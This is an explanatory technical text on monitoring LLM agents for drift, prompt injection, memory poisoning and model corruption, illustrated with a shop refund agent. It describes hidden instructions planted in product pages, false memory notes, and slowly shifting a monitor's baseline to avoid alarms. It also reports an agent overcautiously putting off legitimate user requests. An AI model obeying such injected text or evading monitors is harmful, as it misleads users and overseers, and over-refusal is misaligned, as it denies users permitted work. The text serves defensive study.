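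Correcting the stored fact may not be enough, because the agent can still reply as if nothing had changed. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), a step that repairs the draft reply raised the score on the *STALE* scenarios from 0.686 to 0.736, but it brought no gain on a harder set of cases. An agent's memory can also contain habits learned from an old version of a tool. According to *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026), no one has tested how well agents adapt in that situation.

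### How SkillGuard checks an agent's assumptions

Many agents use skills, which *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as reusable modules that contain a procedure for a recurring kind of task. A skill can be a plain text document with instructions and commands. It may be correct when written and fail a year later because a web address or software package has changed.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, developed SkillGuard to find such outdated skills before they fail. It works in four steps:

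1. A program searches the document for 15 kinds of pattern, including web addresses, version numbers, imported packages and environment variables.
2. A language model adds assumptions that the patterns miss, such as the expected format of a reply. It records the type and value of each assumption and the passage it comes from.
3. The model marks each assumption as operational, if the skill needs it to work, or incidental. SkillGuard keeps only the operational ones, which Fan and colleagues call contracts.
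4. SkillGuard tests the contracts. It can compare them with a list of known changes, or check them against live sources such as package registries and the responses of web addresses.

Suppose the refund agent has a skill for printing return labels. SkillGuard might treat the document as follows.

| Text in the document | Role | Live check |
|---|---|---|
| "Install version 2.4 of the courier's package" | Operational | Look up the version in the package registry |
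| The web address that issues labels | Operational | Send a request and read the response |
| "Read the fee from the field *total*" | Operational | None, if the courier publishes no description of its data |
| "Last edited when version 2.3 was current" | Incidental | Not needed |
| A link to a tutorial | Incidental | Not needed |

When SkillGuard works from a list of known changes, it compares the old value in each change with contracts of a compatible type. It reports a violation if the values match or share at least two meaningful words, though in some cases one shared word of the right type is enough.

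These checks need no labels, and they can detect some concept drift that leaves no trace in the agent's records.

### How well SkillGuard works

To test it, Fan and colleagues built DriftBench, which has 880 pairs of skills and possible changes. In 174 pairs, a language model invented a change that breaks the skill. Another 107 use real changes from package registries and change logs. The other 599 are controls that should not cause an alarm. Of these, 49 have no change, 300 change only the formatting, and 250 change a value the skill doesn't depend on.

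| Method | Drifts detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the old and new text | 30% | 0% |
| Probing every address and version in the document | 30% | 40% |
| Scanning for outdated packages | 11% | 10% |
| Extracting assumptions in one pass with a language model | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with its best model | 76% | 0% |
| Simulated runs of the skill | 100% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, which are variants of just 49 documents. If the controls were independent, the true false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.6%, but because they aren't, it could be higher. The simpler probes did badly because they also tested tutorial links, examples and badges.

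The 40% and the zero are probably not directly comparable. Fan and colleagues report that 60% of the simpler probes' alarms were correct. If the probes had detected 30% of the full benchmark's 281 drifts and raised false alarms on 40% of its 599 controls, they would have raised about 84 correct alarms and 240 false ones, so only 26% would have been correct. The researchers seem to have tested the probes on a different mix of cases.

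The 76% is also less certain than the size of the benchmark suggests. The results for each type of change add up to 32 detections out of 42 drifts, and the researchers estimate that the true rate is between 62% and 88%. The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, had also proposed the invented changes, which may have helped it. The other four models detected between 24% and 62%.

SkillGuard found all eight changed addresses and versions among the 42 drifts, but only three of the five changes to the structure of data. Such structures often appear in prose or sample output, where they are hard to extract. Running the skill would also catch these changes, but it requires a complete working environment.

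Fan and colleagues then tried SkillGuard on 49 real skills without a list of known changes. They had established before the test that 22 of the skills contained real drift. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, for a precision of 86% and a recall of 55%. With so few alarms, the true precision could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%.

The researchers later reclassified the two false alarms as real drift. One was a documentation link that now redirects, a change they describe in their introduction as possibly harmless, so 86% is the safer figure. The missed cases matter more to a maintenance team, and 10 of the 35 skills that SkillGuard did not flag had drifted.

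An alarm that identifies the failed assumption also makes repair easier. With that information, a language model repaired 25 of 32 skills in one round. Given only the information that a skill was out of date, it repaired 2 of 20.

### Why a frozen test hides the change

A shop that keeps its probe tasks and mock database constant can tell whether the agent has changed, but its tests will keep using the old rules and interfaces after the live ones change. If a field's name changes in the live order database but not in the mock one, the agent can pass every probe while its real lookups fail.

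In the earlier example, the shop cut its return window from 30 days to 14, and a quarter of requests came between day 15 and day 30. Suppose the probes have the same mix of requests and their answers still follow the 30-day rule.

| Situation | True success rate | Score on the frozen test |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day policy | 90% | 90% |
| 14-day policy, agent not updated | 70% | 90% |
| 14-day policy, agent updated | 90% | 70% |

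The frozen test fails to detect the loss, then wrongly indicates one when someone repairs the agent. A developer who trusted the score might undo the repair.

### Answers that follow the current rules

The remedy is to store the situation in each test task and work out the correct answer when the test runs. For the refund agent, a task might contain an item, a reason for the return and a delivery date set to 20 days before the test. A program reads the current return window, calculates whether a refund is due and compares the result with what the agent did. Under the 30-day policy the agent should pay the refund, but from the day the window drops below 20 days it should refuse.

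The program must get the return window from the shop's official policy record. If it read the agent's system prompt instead, an outdated prompt would make the program's answer and the agent's answer wrong in the same way, and the check would miss the error. The program also needs the date the new rule takes effect. If the 14 days apply only to purchases after 1 June, the correct answer also depends on the purchase date.

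The choice of tasks matters because most answers are the same under both policies. A request on day 10 gets a refund either way, and a request on day 40 gets none. Only requests between day 15 and day 30 can show that the agent still follows the old rule, but a few are enough. If the test includes five of them and the agent normally fails 10% of the time, the chance of three or more failures is under 1%. If the agent applies the old policy and fails 90% of these tasks, that chance is 99%.

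Researchers already grade tasks that use live data against current answers. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real services, including maps, share prices and web searches. Of its 84 grading programs, 48 fetch the right answer at the time of the test. *LiveMCP-101* (2025) gets its answers from a second agent, which follows a checked plan while the agent under test works. This keeps the answers current, but a change in a tool could break the plan too.

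*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) grades the effects of an agent's tool calls instead of the text of its reply, so its tasks stay valid when the data change. However, 12% of the tasks alter data on a server and need a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm. A shop that tests refunds also needs a sandbox, and has to update the sandbox's interfaces whenever the live ones change.

A written policy may be too imprecise to generate answers from. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) used a judge model to check whether stored answers followed from the policy that the agent's builder received. On compliance tasks, only 28 of 50 did. The judge may have been wrong about some of the other 22, but the policy also defined its terms more narrowly than the people who labelled the data did.

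Correcting such answers one at a time can create new contradictions. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the τ³-bench release changed 29 of 50 airline tasks in an existing benchmark but did not change the policy text. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, one allowing a workaround and the other refusing it. A program that applies one explicit rule to every task avoids such contradictions, but someone first has to decide what the rule means.

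The shop should also keep some frozen tasks. If the agent's score falls only on the current tasks, the rules or interfaces have probably changed. A fall on both sets suggests a fault in the agent.

### Changes that nobody has written down

SkillGuard and generated answers both depend on someone updating the source. After a product recall, customers might want a replacement instead of a refund, and the shop's managers might agree without rewriting the policy. Every web address would still work and every generated answer would still follow the written policy, so the agent would pass all its tests while doing something the shop no longer wants.

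Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, studied agents whose written policy differs from the real requirement. They used *τ-bench* tasks whose answer key contradicted the policy text, and treated the answer key as the real requirement. For example, the airline's policy promises insured passengers a refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons, but the answer key also accepts other unforeseen reasons. The researchers wrote 30 variants of such tasks.

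Gemini 3 Pro solved 66% of the original airline tasks but only 1% of the airline variants. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 62% of the originals and 30% of the variants. The variant scores are low partly because Choi and colleagues looked for tasks that four models, including these two, consistently failed. The failures still show that a monitor that enforces the written policy can't solve the problem, because it would approve every wrong refusal.

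Only people who know what the business wants can supply the missing rule, for instance by reviewing a random sample of finished tasks. Their explanations are more useful than a pass or fail result. When Choi and colleagues gave Gemini's memory system only a pass or fail after each task, it solved 31% of the airline variants. It solved 74% when the feedback also explained what the agent should have done, and it solved 90% with a policy clarification written by a person.

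## Inputs designed to make an agent fail

An adversarial input is one that someone has designed to make an agent fail or act wrongly. It differs from drift, such as a shop rewriting its return policy, because an attacker chooses the input to mislead the agent, may use it only rarely, and can adapt it to the monitor.

An attacker can choose inputs that target an agent's weakest point. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), three leading models attacked one another in 21 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 25 of 315 contests, or 7.9%. Nine of those losses came from the 15 contests in which it had to keep a secret such as a password, and it lost only 5% of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one of its 15 contests over secrets, but 8 of 15 when the attacker claimed false authority. Ordinary customers might rarely trigger such a weakness, but an attacker who has found it can exploit it repeatedly.

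Tests that compare distributions also miss rare attacks. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) replaced some of one model's texts with another's and ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on samples of 22,000 texts. The test missed a difference of one percentage point in the mix but detected differences of four and five points. An attack on one request in a thousand would be ten times rarer than the change the test missed.

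An attacker can keep rewriting an input until the monitor no longer raises an alarm, whereas an accidental fault, such as a renamed database field, doesn't change in response to monitoring. Ma, Li and colleagues report in *AutoDojo* (2026) that published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt.

### Hidden instructions, wasted steps and false memories

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and has no formal way to tell them apart. Anyone who can write something the agent will read can therefore try to give it orders. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose the shop also lists products from outside sellers, and one seller hides a sentence in a product page that tells AI agents to refuse all returns. A customer with a valid claim then gets a polite refusal, and the order record looks normal.

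Other inputs use up the agent's steps. A very long document, or a set of records that keep referring to one another, can keep the agent searching until it reaches its step limit or the harness has to shorten the conversation. The attacker only needs the task to go unfinished. System metrics can help reveal this attack because steps and token use per task rise, but they also rise for difficult, legitimate requests.

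False entries in the agent's memory do damage for longer. Someone might get the agent to note, falsely, that the shop has extended its return window for one brand. If customers' conversations share a memory, the agent may use that note in other people's cases weeks later. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a day, the agent retrieves the false note for 2% of them, and it gets 80% of those wrong. It then makes 16 wrong decisions a day until someone deletes the note.

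When a false note in an agent's memory causes mistakes, the conversations in which they happen contain no suspicious text, so a check on incoming messages finds nothing. Probe tasks that start with an empty memory also miss the problem. A shop using such an agent can guard against it by storing the source and date of every note and comparing notes about policy with the official record. If the agent saves notes through a tool, a check on tool calls may also catch the false note as the agent writes it.

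(An input can also activate a trigger that someone has hidden in the model's weights, but then the model itself is at fault.)

### Success under attack

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a widely used test of how agents cope with hidden instructions. It has 97 user tasks in four settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, gives 629 attack cases. A program checks the final state of the accounts and files, and the researchers report three quantities:

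- **Success without attack** is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody interferes.
- **Success under attack** is the share of attack cases in which the agent solves the user's task and does nothing harmful on the side.
- **The attacker's success rate** is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Success under attack is the measure of capability because it counts the user's tasks that the agent completes when someone has tampered with what it reads. It falls when an attack disrupts those tasks, whatever the attacker's goal. For example, an agent that uses up all its steps on a hidden instruction and then gives up has failed the user, even though the attacker's success rate stays at zero.

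A low attack success rate can be a sign of a weak agent. In Debenedetti and colleagues' original results, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints, the attacker succeeded against Command R+ in 1% of cases and against GPT-4o in 48%. But Command R+ solved only 25% of the tasks without an attack, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. A model that can't complete the user's task often can't complete the attacker's either. Excessive caution can also lower the rate. In tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default prompt, but the agent often put off its own user's financial requests when they lacked some detail. An operator who tracked only the attack success rate could therefore mistake a broken or overcautious agent for a safer one.

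Attacks are rare, so an average over all traffic hides a drop in the agent's success rate under attack, just as it hid Anthropic's routing fault. The shop has to measure attacked tasks separately. It can do this in a sandbox by adding harmless test instructions to copies of ordinary tasks, then comparing the agent's results on each copy with its results on the original.

### Results from 2026

Many of the figures that model companies publish are the share of attacks that succeeded or the share that failed. In the table, the results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The results of OpenAI's own tests come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last two rows come from VentureBeat.

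| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 0.5% in one attempt, 5.5% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan | 16.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions | 3.77% on average |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions | 0.21% on average |
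| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% in one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol and the two for Opus 4.6 show how much attack success depends on the test and the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded in another. Added safeguards lowered the 78.6% success rate only to 57.1%.

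Some situations were probably easy to attack, while in others almost every attempt failed. If every attempt against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 79% after eight attempts, but it took them 200. An average over situations therefore understates the risk in the worst ones.

Newer models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that an attacker who adapted to the model's behaviour succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in a web browser without extra safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate against Opus 5. Both tests used 129 browser scenarios, but the figures are comparable only if the Opus 5 test also left out the extra safeguards.

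None of these numbers measures how many of the users' own tasks the agents completed. *CorrGRPO* reports task completion with and without attacks, as well as the attackers' success rate, for a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. Before extra training, the model solved 28.6% of tasks without an attack and 14.6% under attack, and attackers reached their goal in 3.9% of cases. After training on similar tasks, the figures were 95.2%, 84.4% and 1.5%. The test without attacks had only 21 cases, so it is uncertain whether attacks really halved the untrained model's completion rate. But judged only by the attackers' success rate, the untrained model would have looked nearly safe, even though it failed 85% of the tasks under attack.

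### What the defences cost

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the *AgentDojo* tasks to compare several ways of detecting or blocking hidden instructions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, averaged over four standard attacks. GPT-4o is an old model, but the table clearly shows the trade-offs between the methods.

| Defence | Success without attack | Success under attack | Attacker's success rate | False alarms |
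|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 69% | 16.1% | none |
| Small text classifier | 38% | 21% | 2.6% | 62% |
| Language model as classifier | 81% | 21% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Filter on permitted tools | 66% | 66% | 2.3% | not reported |
| MELON | 68% | 59% | 0.2% | 9% |
| MELON, with the user's request repeated | 76% | 69% | 0.3% | not reported |

The false-alarm rate is the share of the 97 attack-free tasks that set off an alarm. Even a low rate matters because attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests contain an attack, a method with a 9% false-alarm rate raises about 900 false alarms and at most 10 real ones. A 1% rate would still produce about 100 false alarms.

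### Classifiers on incoming text

A classifier can check each document, web page or tool result for instructions meant for the agent before the agent uses it. It needs access to all incoming text but not to the user's task. Zhu and colleagues tested a small classifier, a version of the language model DeBERTa, and it raised an alarm on 62% of harmless tasks. GPT-4o in the same role raised none, but the test had only 97 tasks, so its actual rate of false alarms could be as high as 3%.

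Surprisingly, the agent solved 69% of users' tasks under attack without any defence, but only 21% with GPT-4o as a classifier. The rate fell because the system stopped the whole run whenever the classifier found suspicious text, including text that the agent would have ignored. Someone who only wanted to disrupt the shop could therefore plant suspicious sentences to make the system stop. Removing the suspicious passage and continuing would avoid this, provided the passage contains nothing the task requires.

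How well a classifier detects an attack also depends on the attack's wording. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a classifier built to detect such attacks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard blocked all the standard attacks, but the success rate rose to 28% when the attacker could adapt the wording.

### Departures from the user's task

Another method checks what the agent does instead of what it reads. If a customer asks about a delivery date, the agent has no reason to pay a refund, so an attempt to call the refund tool should raise an alarm. This requires stating clearly which actions the task allows.

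Zhu and colleagues tested a filter in which a language model chose the permitted tools before the agent started. They give no false-alarm rate, but the agent's success rate without an attack fell from 80% to 66%, which suggests how often the filter removed a tool the agent needed. With another OpenAI model, o3-mini, the filter blocked nearly all tools. The attacker's success rate fell to zero, and the agent's success rate without an attack fell from 58% to 4%.

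An attacker can get around a filter that checks only which tools an agent calls by using only permitted tools. For example, when a customer asks for a refund, a hidden instruction could make the agent send the money to a different account. The filter therefore has to check the values in each call as well as the tool's name.

Vague requests are harder to protect because there is little to compare the agent's actions with. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users didn't name an action and left the agent to follow whatever the content said, as in "deal with this email". Methods that restrict actions still did comparatively well in their tests. Of five defences that had nearly stopped the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls, also held against adaptive ones.

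### The same task with and without the suspect content

The most direct way to find out whether a text changed the agent's decision is to run the task again without that text. The shop could replay a refused refund in a sandbox, five times with the outside seller's product page and five times with a neutral description of the same product. Several runs of each are necessary because the agent's decisions also vary by chance. If the seller's text had no effect, the probability that the agent would grant the refund every time without it and never with it would be below one in a thousand.

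This comparison shows that the text influenced the decision, but not whether it should have. A product page may truthfully state that an item is custom-made and can't be returned, so someone still has to read the text and judge whether the influence was appropriate. The method also requires a suspect text to test, and a false note in the agent's memory may be easy to overlook. Replaying failed tasks while removing one group of recent notes at a time can narrow the search.

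MELON reverses the comparison: it keeps the suspect content and takes away the user's request. It works in four steps:

1. The agent handles the task as usual and proposes its next tool call.
2. A second run receives everything the tools have returned so far. In place of the user's request, it gets a neutral instruction to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it.
3. MELON stores every tool call from the second run, because the agent may act on a hidden instruction later in the original run.
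4. An embedding model compares the proposed call with the stored ones. If the similarity is above 0.8, MELON stops the agent before the call goes through.

MELON is based on the idea that if an agent makes the same tool call with and without the user's request, the call was probably prompted by the content it read. MELON lowered the attacker's success rate from 16.1% to 0.2% but required about twice as many model calls. Its nine false alarms all came from tasks in which the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues consider these cases genuine security risks, but the agent still fails a user who depends on such a list.

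Across three models, MELON missed 66 attacks of the strongest of the four types. In 73% of them, the attacker reached the goal through the text of the reply, which MELON doesn't check. The seller's hidden sentence would work the same way, because an agent that wrongly refuses a refund may not call any tool. Replaying the task without the seller's text could still reveal the attack.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the error rate falls exponentially with the number of second runs, each with different neutral instructions. The proof assumes that the runs' errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same hostile text each time.

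### Error rates by source

If the shop records where each text came from, it can calculate the agent's error rate separately for every seller, website or account. This needs verified outcomes, so it is slower than the other methods, but it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

Suppose the agent normally gets 10% of cases wrong, and one seller's hidden text raises this to 60% for that seller's products. The shop's overall error rate would barely move, but among 20 checked cases from that seller there would be about 12 errors instead of 2. With 500 sellers, the shop needs a strict limit to avoid false alarms. If it investigates any seller with 9 or more errors in 20 cases, the chance of even one false alarm among all 500 is about 3%, and it detects the dishonest seller 94% of the time. With only 10 checked cases per seller and a limit of 7 errors, the chance of detection falls to 38%.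 (These rates are calculated for independent cases, not measured in a real service.)

An attacker can avoid this check by spreading the attack over many accounts, each with too few cases to stand out. New accounts also have no history to compare against. Grouping accounts by age or payment details may help, but each additional grouping makes false alarms more likely.

### Moving the monitor's baseline

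An attacker can also exploit the monitor. Many monitors regularly update their baseline for normal performance so that seasonal changes don't cause constant alarms. Suppose the shop raises an alarm when a week's error rate is at least 3 points above the average of the previous four weeks. If hidden instructions push the rate up by one point a week, the difference never exceeds 2.5 points. After 20 weeks, the error rate has gone from 10% to 30% without an alarm. A baseline fixed at 10% would have raised one in the third week. Chance variation would make both results less exact, but a slow attack would still be harder to detect with a moving baseline.

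False labels can also weaken a detector. If customer complaints serve as labels, an attacker can complain about correct decisions and praise wrong ones. If this reverses a quarter of all labels at random, an error rate of 20% appears as 35% and one of 30% appears as 40%, so a rise of 10 points looks like a rise of 5. To detect that rise in a single check with a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power, the shop would need about 570 labelled tasks after the change instead of about 110.

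*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) tested how well drift detectors cope with such interference. It used 12 data streams of 1 to 9.6 million cases, six artificial and six from fields such as physics and network security. Five established detectors, including two variants of DDM, signaled when a decision tree that learned from the stream should adapt to a change. One experiment gave 5% to 25% of the cases a wrong label. Another inserted between 10 and 100 batches of 250 artificial cases, each batch imitating a coherent new pattern.

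With 5% or 10% wrong labels, accuracy fell but remained acceptable. As the share grew, all five detectors began to fail, and on many streams the decision tree came close to guessing at random. Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector, a small neural network that reduces the influence of suspicious cases, showed no sharp decline even at 25%. It also ranked first on all 12 streams in both experiments. The accuracy results are safer evidence than their robustness score, which is hard to interpret. They define it as a relative loss of performance, which should make a low score good, but they treat a high score as good in their tables.

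The study covers only part of the problem for an agent. Its decision tree kept learning, so a false alarm could make it learn from poisoned data, which can't happen to an agent with frozen weights. The researchers also used random wrong labels, whereas a real attacker would choose them, and they did not test what happens when someone slowly shifts the baseline. They do point out that strange inputs can use up the time of the people who label unusual cases, leaving fewer labels for real changes. That problem applies directly to a shop.

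To resist poisoning, the shop can keep a second baseline from a period it has checked and never update it automatically. It can also limit how much any one account contributes to the moving baseline. Staff can verify a random sample of tasks themselves, so that false complaints don't affect the result. The fixed baseline will also raise alarms when honest customers change their habits. Someone then has to review the cases and decide whether to reset it, because an automatic reset would let the attacker poison this baseline too.

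## Detecting an altered or corrupted model

A hostile input can fool a sound model, but sometimes the model itself or the machine running it is faulty, even though the prompts, tools and customers haven't changed. The table lists four such faults separately.

| What has happened | Example with the refund agent | Does the checksum of the weights file change? |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged weights | A disk error alters part of the stored model | Yes |
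| Faulty computation on sound weights | A chip occasionally multiplies two numbers wrongly | No |
| Replacement or compression | The provider serves a smaller version under the old name | Yes, but customers can't see the file |
| Malicious alteration | Someone retrains the model to approve any refund request that contains a certain phrase | Yes, if it happens after the operator recorded the checksum |

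### What a checksum proves

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from all the bytes of a file. With a cryptographic method such as SHA-256, changing one bit of the file gives a completely different checksum, and random damage has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving the checksum the same. The operator records the checksum when the model passes its tests and recalculates it later. If the two match, the file has not changed.

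Disks can corrupt the data they store. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 41-month study by the storage company NetApp, which found over 400,000 checksum mismatches on 1.53 million disk drives. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, which software found only by rereading the stored data.

A match doesn't show whether the model was good when the operator recorded the checksum, which file the server loaded, or whether the copy in the chip's memory is still intact. An attacker who can replace the weights may be able to replace the recorded checksum too, so the operator should keep the record somewhere else or sign it digitally.

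A checksum also can't detect faulty computation, because it covers only the stored numbers. If a chip calculates that 7 × 8 is 57, the file still contains the correct 7 and 8. A checksum of the weights would have matched throughout Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug.

### Silent hardware errors

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that causes no crash or error message. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor that miscalculated powers of numbers, but only for particular values. Neither the logs nor the health data of the affected machines showed the problem.

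Meta (2025) estimates that about one device in a thousand now has such a fault. If each copy of a large model runs on eight chips, about 0.8% of copies have at least one faulty chip. Even if the success rate of those copies fell by 30 percentage points, the average across the service would fall by only about a quarter of a point.

Chip faults that corrupt data can depend on temperature, voltage, age and the numbers being processed, so a chip may pass a test and fail the next day. Meta runs long tests on each machine during maintenance, every 45 to 60 days, and very short tests alongside normal work. Meta (2022) reported that the short tests found 70% of data corruptions within 15 days, but only the maintenance tests could find the other 30%.

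Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). For a later model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes software that immediately repeats any training step with suspicious measurements and compares each chip's intermediate results. The software repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats, or about one in 6,700 of all steps, revealed real hardware corruption.

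Providers keep fine-tuning the models behind deployed agents, and fine-tuning on a faulty machine produces a damaged model with a valid checksum. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. The study compared training on each faulty machine with the same training on a healthy one. Healthy machines gave identical results in this setup, so any difference came from the fault.

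In one part of the model, the share of wrong values ranged from zero on some machines to 2.9% on the worst. The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on several sets of questions. On one set, the healthy machine produced a model with 90.8% accuracy, and most of the faulty machines produced models within a percentage point of that. One faulty machine produced a model that got every question wrong, after its training error jumped suddenly near the end of training.

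That machine had made fewer than two errors per billion values in the earlier test, while the machine with 2.9% wrong values produced a model with 90.6% accuracy. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to the damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) also points out that some large errors fade as training continues, while others do lasting harm.

Faults can also occur while a finished model answers requests. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately introduced such faults. One fault led to a crash or a wrong result in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of doing harm, the figure for eight would be 86%, so the faults seem to act independently. The experiments don't measure how often faults occur in a real service.

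### Checking the computation

A program can put a kind of checksum inside the calculation. A language model's computation is mostly multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a chip multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6). The results are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39, which add up to 56. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a fault turns the 39 into 38, the first total becomes 55 and no longer matches the second.

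Rounding makes this harder. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no odd numbers between 256 and 512, so a correct total of 301 becomes 300 or 302. The program has to tolerate small differences, so it misses small faults. Ma and colleagues found that the method did not detect errors reliably. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) reported that the method raised false alarms on healthy machines when it had to use BF16.

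Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating the computation may be the best way to detect such errors. If the operator repeats only a sample of requests, a rare fault can take weeks to detect. Suppose a faulty machine handles 50,000 requests a day and corrupts one reply in 10,000, or five a day. An operator who repeats 1% of requests on another machine will catch a corrupted reply about once every 20 days. The software also has to perform every calculation in a fixed order, or two healthy machines may give different replies.

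### Comparing the provider's replies

A business that rents its model from a provider can't inspect the weights or the chips, so it can only send prompts and study the responses. The provider might have compressed the model by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, or replaced it with another model.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares replies using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), described earlier for comparing old and new requests. In a typical test, the shop collects ten replies to each of 25 prompts at release, then ten more per prompt later. A program counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same character. For example, "refund" and "refuse" match in four positions. MMD then works as before, with this count as the measure of similarity.

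The method needs no special access, but it often misses compression. When *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested it on a smaller model, its power to detect a compressed version stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about what chance would give at the usual 5% significance level.

An agent's choice of tool may be more informative than the wording of its reply. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to tool choices. Two samples count as similar only if they come from the same prompt template and the agent chose the same option. For one template, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in how often the agent chose each option. If the refund agent goes from looking up the order in 70% of cases to 50%, and from asking a question in 20% to 40%, while still passing 10% to staff, the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

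The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests by Dima and colleagues compare features of the text, such as its length and emotional tone. Simple word counts worked best. With 11,000 texts in each sample, they detected a 3-percentage-point difference in the mix of two models 97% of the time, but never detected a 2-point difference. With 22,000 texts, they detected a 2-point difference 84% of the time. This method is sensitive, but each sample contained millions of tokens.

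### The rank-based uniformity test

A dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that uses ordinary prompts from real users and sends each one only once. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model, so the test works only for models whose weights are public. It has four steps:

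1. The tester sends 100 prompts to the provider and gets 100 replies per prompt from the trusted copy.
2. The trusted copy ranks every possible next token by probability. A reply's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of its tokens, so a reply made of likely words gets a low score.
3. For each prompt, the tester finds the position of the provider's reply among the 100 local ones. If its score is higher than 30 of theirs, its position is 0.30.
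4. If the models are the same, the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A statistical test checks whether they are.

If the provider's model chooses unlikely words more often, its replies cluster near 1.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their traffic to an altered model, and averaged the test's power over these shares. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for three small models compressed to 4 bits, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13 for the 8-bit versions. The test had a 5% false-alarm risk, so it did no better than chance on two of the 8-bit versions. MMD did about as badly on the 8-bit models.

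### Log-probability tracking

Some providers return more than text. With each token they send log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable model services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did this. Their test works as follows:

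1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, with its log probabilities.
2. The tester repeats this ten times in each of the two periods to be compared.
3. For each token i, a program averages the log probabilities in each period, which gives a_i(old) and a_i(new).
4. The test statistic S is the average of |a_i(old) − a_i(new)| over all the tokens.
5. The program finds the p-value by shuffling the replies between the two periods, as with MMD.

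Suppose the averages for three tokens move from −0.50, −1.50 and −2.80 to −0.62, −1.38 and −2.86. Then S = (0.12 + 0.12 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.10. If only one shuffle in a thousand gives 0.10 or more, the model or something around it has almost certainly changed.

One arbitrary letter is enough because most changes to a model affect all its weights, and therefore almost every output. To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that alters a model in 58 ways of varying strength. They applied it to five small models, with changes that included fine-tuning, removing some of the weights and adding random noise. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example and the removal of about 0.1% of the weights, whereas MMD detected removal only when half the weights were gone.

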